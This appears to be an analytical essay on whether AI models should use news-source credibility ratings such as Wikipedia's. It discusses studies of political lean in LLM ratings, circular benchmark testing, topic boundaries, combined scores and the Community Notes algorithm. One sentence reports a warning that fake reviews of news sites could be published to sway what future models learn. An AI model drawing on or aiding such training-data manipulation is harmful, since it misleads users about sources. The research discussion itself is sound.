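Republicans therefore received 2.3 times as many helpful notes as Democrats, even though a random sample of posts contained more from Democrats. Renault and colleagues conclude that bias among the raters can't explain the result, but that seems right for only part of the difference. Republicans' posts received 1.5 times as many proposed notes, and those notes were rated helpful 1.5 times as often, which together produce the 2.3. The requirement for agreement applies only to the second ratio. If Democrats wrote most of the notes, they may have searched Republican posts more thoroughly and found more of the errors there. However, if they had also flagged Republican posts carelessly, a smaller share of those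 notes should have been rated helpful, and instead a larger share was.

The difference also varied by topic. Among posts with helpful notes, Republicans wrote 82% of those on health, 73% on politics, 69% on science and 64% on the economy. A single correction for political bias would therefore fit some topics badly.

These studies are about people who post on social media, so they can't show whether Wikipedia's editors are fair to a particular newspaper. A more direct test would compare left-leaning and right-leaning outlets that only just missed a good rating. If editors are harsher on right-leaning outlets, the right-leaning ones in this group should be more accurate. Researchers could draw statements at random from each side, remove the outlets' names, and have checkers of mixed politics compare the statements with court records, official figures and original documents. With 200 statements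 from each side, they would detect a gap between 80% and 90% accuracy about four times in five. The test would exclude outlets rated far lower because the average accuracy of all low-rated outlets also depends on how many very inaccurate ones each side has.

### Political lean in models' own ratings

Leaving the lists out would not make a model neutral, because training already leads models to rate some sources as more credible than others. In an updated version of *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate the credibility of 7,523 news websites from 0 to 1, given only each site's web address. The models were current in 2024. On the sites that all nine rated, the models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.79 with each other, but only 0.50 with human experts' ratings.

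Yang and Menczer measured the political lean of nine models by subtracting the expert rating from the model's rating for each of 2,683 sites, then comparing the differences for sites with mostly Democratic and mostly Republican audiences. Seven models rated left-leaning sites more favourably, relative to the experts, than right-leaning ones. Telling a model that it was a Republican made its ratings favour right-leaning sites, and telling it that it was an Independent usually brought its ratings closest to the experts'.

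*News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) compared three models' credibility ratings with those of experts from Media Bias/Fact Check and with public ratings from surveys. The table shows the correlations for 27 US outlets.

| Rater | Experts | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
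| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.36 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Experts | – | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 |

The models were much closer to the experts than to any political group. Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that models may seem to lean left because they follow experts, whose ratings are closer to those of Democrats. This can't fully explain Yang and Menczer's earlier result, because they had already subtracted the expert ratings and still found a lean in most models. Their measure treats the experts as neutral, so if the experts were too generous to left-leaning outlets, the models' true lean would be larger than the measured one.

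Nobody has established where the models' ratings of outlets come from. Khan and colleagues found that models don't rank outlets higher for appearing often near the phrase "journalistic standards" in large collections of training text. Fox News ranked low even though it appeared near the phrase more often than CNN and the BBC, which ranked high. How the texts describe an outlet probably matters more than how often they mention it.

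### What changes when a list becomes part of a model

On Wikipedia, editors can still debate a citation after its source has been rated. They can decide that a poorly rated source is acceptable for one uncontroversial fact, or that a well-rated one is wrong about something. A model may apply the same rating automatically in millions of answers, most of which nobody reviews. A wrong rating that affects a few dozen Wikipedia articles could then affect every answer that draws on the source.

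A second chatbot may not catch the error, since models agree with each other more than with experts. Chatbots may also get their source ratings from the same supplier. In *News Reliability Ratings*, NewsGuard lists AI providers among its customers and reports covering more than 35,000 sources, which account for over 95% of online engagement with news. If several chatbots rely on the same ratings, a user who compares their answers is partly consulting the same judgement several times.

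A model may also fail to learn that a rating applies only to certain topics. If it is trained on the ADL's three ratings, for example, it might learn only to distrust the ADL somewhat on every topic. A developer who keeps the ratings in a table outside the model can at least check that the right row was used.

A table is also easier to correct. In February 2026 Wikipedia's editors blacklisted Archive.today, a site that stores copies of web pages, after it altered some of its copies. A developer with a table can add that in minutes. A model that learned its source ratings from 2025 data will keep treating the copies as faithful until someone retrains or overrides it. Sources also have no obvious way to appeal a model's rating. The ADL can ask Wikipedia's editors for a new debate, but it can't easily find out what a model has learned about it.

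Source ratings built into a model may be self-perpetuating. If chatbots stop citing an outlet, journalists and researchers who use chatbots will cite it less, and editors who judge sources partly by reputation will see less evidence in its favour. No one seems to have measured this effect, but it would most hurt small outlets whose reputations depend on a few citations.

Models can also misidentify sources. Five of the nine models in Yang and Menczer's study mistook aldf.com, the website of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. A system with topic ratings that made this mistake would judge a medical charity by an animal welfare group's record. Yang and Menczer also warn that someone could publish fake reviews of news sites to influence what future models learn.

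### Circular testing

Researchers often grade a model's source ratings against public lists that the model may have read in training, so a model can score well by recalling the lists instead of judging the sources. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), for example, compared three models' ratings with those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check.

If a test uses a list of reliable and unreliable outlets as its answer key, a more accurate model can get a lower score. Suppose the list is right about 85% of outlets. A model that has memorised the list will score 100%, although it is right only 85% of the time. Another model judges the outlets for itself and is right about 95% of them. If its mistakes are unrelated to the list's, it will agree with the list on only 81.5% of outlets (0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15).

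Wenzel Neves and colleagues checked models' explanations of their ratings for signs of memorisation. AllSides or Media Bias/Fact Check appeared in 1.8% of GPT-OSS's explanations, 0.04% of Llama's and none of Mixtral's. The researchers conclude that GPT-OSS and Llama were trained on data that included expert ratings. Mixtral may have been too, because a model can use a rating without mentioning it.

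The same doubt applies to Liao and Cao's finding that a model's ranking of eight outlets closely matched Media Bias/Fact Check's. Across seven models, the larger ones tended to distinguish more sharply between outlets and to match the website's order more closely. A test on eight famous outlets can't show whether larger models are better at evaluating outlets or have just memorized more of what people have written about them.

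Testing the model on a different list from the one used in training helps less than it seems to, because the lists agree with each other and may share errors. A better test would compare the model's ratings with checked statements, or use outlets that nobody had rated when its training data ended. This matters even more for topic ratings than for overall ones, because few lists contain topic ratings and a developer may be tempted to train and test on the same few hundred rows of Wikipedia's table.

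### Where a topic ends

Topic-specific ratings limit the damage from a mistaken rating. If editors were too harsh on the ADL, a single low score would have removed both its work on American extremism and its statements about Israel from a model's answers. With three ratings, the mistake affects only part of what the ADL publishes. Editors should also find it easier to agree, since they can accept that an outlet is poor on one subject without rejecting its other work.

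People then disagree about where one topic ends and another begins. Suppose the ADL reports an assault at a protest about Gaza on an American campus and calls it an antisemitic attack by extremists. The report could fall under US extremism or the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. If a system converts the ADL's ratings on those topics to 90% and 30%, the report gets a weight of 2.20 as a report on extremism and −0.85 as a report on the conflict, so it counts as either strong evidence for the claim or moderate evidence against it.

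Wikipedia editors argue in public about where one topic ends and another begins. In an AI system, that boundary may depend on a classifier that a few engineers wrote and nobody outside the company has seen. A developer could follow a public list of source ratings exactly and still make the most important decision, which topic a question belongs to, in private. Publishing the topic definitions and the topic the system chose for each question would make that decision visible.

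People can also define a topic to fit a source's mistakes after seeing them. Suppose an outlet is right 80% of the time on each of 20 topics, and someone checks ten statements per topic. There is about a 49% chance that the outlet will, purely by luck, get five or fewer right on at least one topic. A critic could present that topic as the outlet's weak subject. Raters should therefore define the topics before they look at the record, and check new statements before lowering a source's rating on any topic.

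### Differences between language editions

Editorial consensus differs between Wikipedia's language editions. English Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted several pro-Russian disinformation websites, but in 2022 the European Union's East StratCom Task Force, which monitors Russian disinformation, reported that the Russian, Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese editions were citing such sites. A developer who used each edition's sourcing habits for questions in that language would teach the model to trust those sites, along with the Iranian state media that Persian Wikipedia relies on.

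Using the English ratings everywhere creates a different problem. English-speaking editors have debated few local newspapers in Vietnam, for example, so these papers would have no rating, or one based on the few times an English article cited them. The political categories may not fit other countries either. Wenzel Neves and colleagues note that Media Bias/Fact Check developed its left–right scale mainly for the United States, where two parties dominate, and that the scale may misplace outlets in Germany's multiparty system.

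Models probably already apply much the same standard in every language. In that study, asking in German instead of English had little effect on the accuracy of the ratings. The comparison covers only two languages, from two wealthy democracies, but it suggests that a user who switches languages won't automatically get a different community's view of the sources.

### Keeping several lists apart

One remedy is to combine several lists. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* does this, with one score for each of 24,000 websites in more than 100 countries. Lin and colleagues published a similar combined score. An average reduces errors that only one rater makes, and it covers many more sites than most single lists. But it hides disagreement between raters, as these examples from Lin and colleagues show. All scores run from 0 to 1.

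| Outlet | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Fact-checkers | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Chicago Tribune | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

Fox News and Common Dreams, a progressive website, have nearly the same combined score. The three raters roughly agree about Fox News, but their scores for Common Dreams range from very poor to fairly good. A system that keeps the raters' scores separate can treat the two outlets differently, for example by looking for another source whenever the raters disagree. It could also keep Wikipedia's topic ratings alongside the single scores instead of losing them in an average.

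### Showing the rating to the user

A chatbot could also tell the user which rating it used, who gave it, when and why. A reader who distrusts Wikipedia's editors could then discount their view. Research on social media suggests that giving reasons helps. *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* compared a simple warning from experts with a note that explained what was wrong with a misleading post. When the post favoured the reader's own side, the note increased how misleading readers judged it to be by more than the warning did, by 2.4 percentage points among Biden supporters and 4.5 points among Trump supporters. For posts that favoured the other side, there was no significant difference. The gains are small, but they occurred on the posts that people are usually most reluctant to doubt.

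Letting users pick their own list is riskier. When Yang and Menczer gave models a party identity, the models rated outlets on that side too generously. Users who choose a list for its politics could get the same bias.

### Scoring sources by later outcomes

Later events show whether some statements were right, so a panel of raters doesn't have to judge them. For example, a newspaper might report that a company will close a factory, or that a bill has enough votes to pass. A system could record such statements when the newspaper publishes them and score them months later, separately for each topic, without relying on anyone's opinion of the newspaper.

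Checking outlets' statements against outcomes works best for sport, business and elections, and worst for subjects with no agreed outcome, including much of the dispute about the ADL. An outlet that makes only safe statements will have a better record than one that breaks difficult stories, so comparisons should use statements about the same events where possible. Someone still has to decide what counts as the outcome, and official figures can also be wrong or political.

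### Agreement between opposed raters

Community Notes offers a way to use opinions without letting the larger side win. Stefan Wojcik and colleagues described the basic algorithm in 2022. It predicts how each user will rate each note:

*predicted rating = a + r + n + v × w*

Here a is the average rating, r is how generous the rater usually is, v is the rater's viewpoint, w is the note's viewpoint, and n is how helpful the note is after allowing for viewpoint. The program looks for the values that best reproduce the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. It infers viewpoints from who agrees with whom, not from what raters say about their politics. It approves a note only if n is high enough.

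For example, suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of −1 and 20 have a viewpoint of +1. The average rating is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and the penalty is small enough to ignore.

| | Helpful, larger group | Helpful, smaller group | Helpful, all raters | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0 |
| Note 2 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.2 |

Note 1 wins a simple vote, but the formula attributes all of its support to viewpoint (w = −0.4) and none to helpfulness. Note 2 scores higher because both groups like it. Recruiting more raters from the larger group would help Note 1 in the vote but wouldn't raise its score, which makes the method harder to manipulate.

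The same calculation could rate sources if raters scored pairs of source and topic, such as Fox News on climate, instead of notes. The raters' viewpoints might then need to vary by topic too, because people who disagree about taxes won't necessarily divide the same way over Israel or vaccines. Bhadani, Flammini and colleagues (2020) propose using the political diversity of a site's audience, a simpler signal that needs no votes. That could work for general news, but it is little help in rating a specialist journal with a narrow readership.

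Agreement between opponents is hard to get. Only about 9% of the notes in the study by Renault and colleagues were rated helpful, and just 13 of 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts were. A source that one side rejects will get a low n even if it is accurate, so a low n should be taken to mean that the raters disagree, not that the source is unreliable. Opposed groups can also agree on something false. Where later outcomes are known, researchers could check whether sources with a high n are right more often before anyone relies on the method for topics where nothing can be checked.
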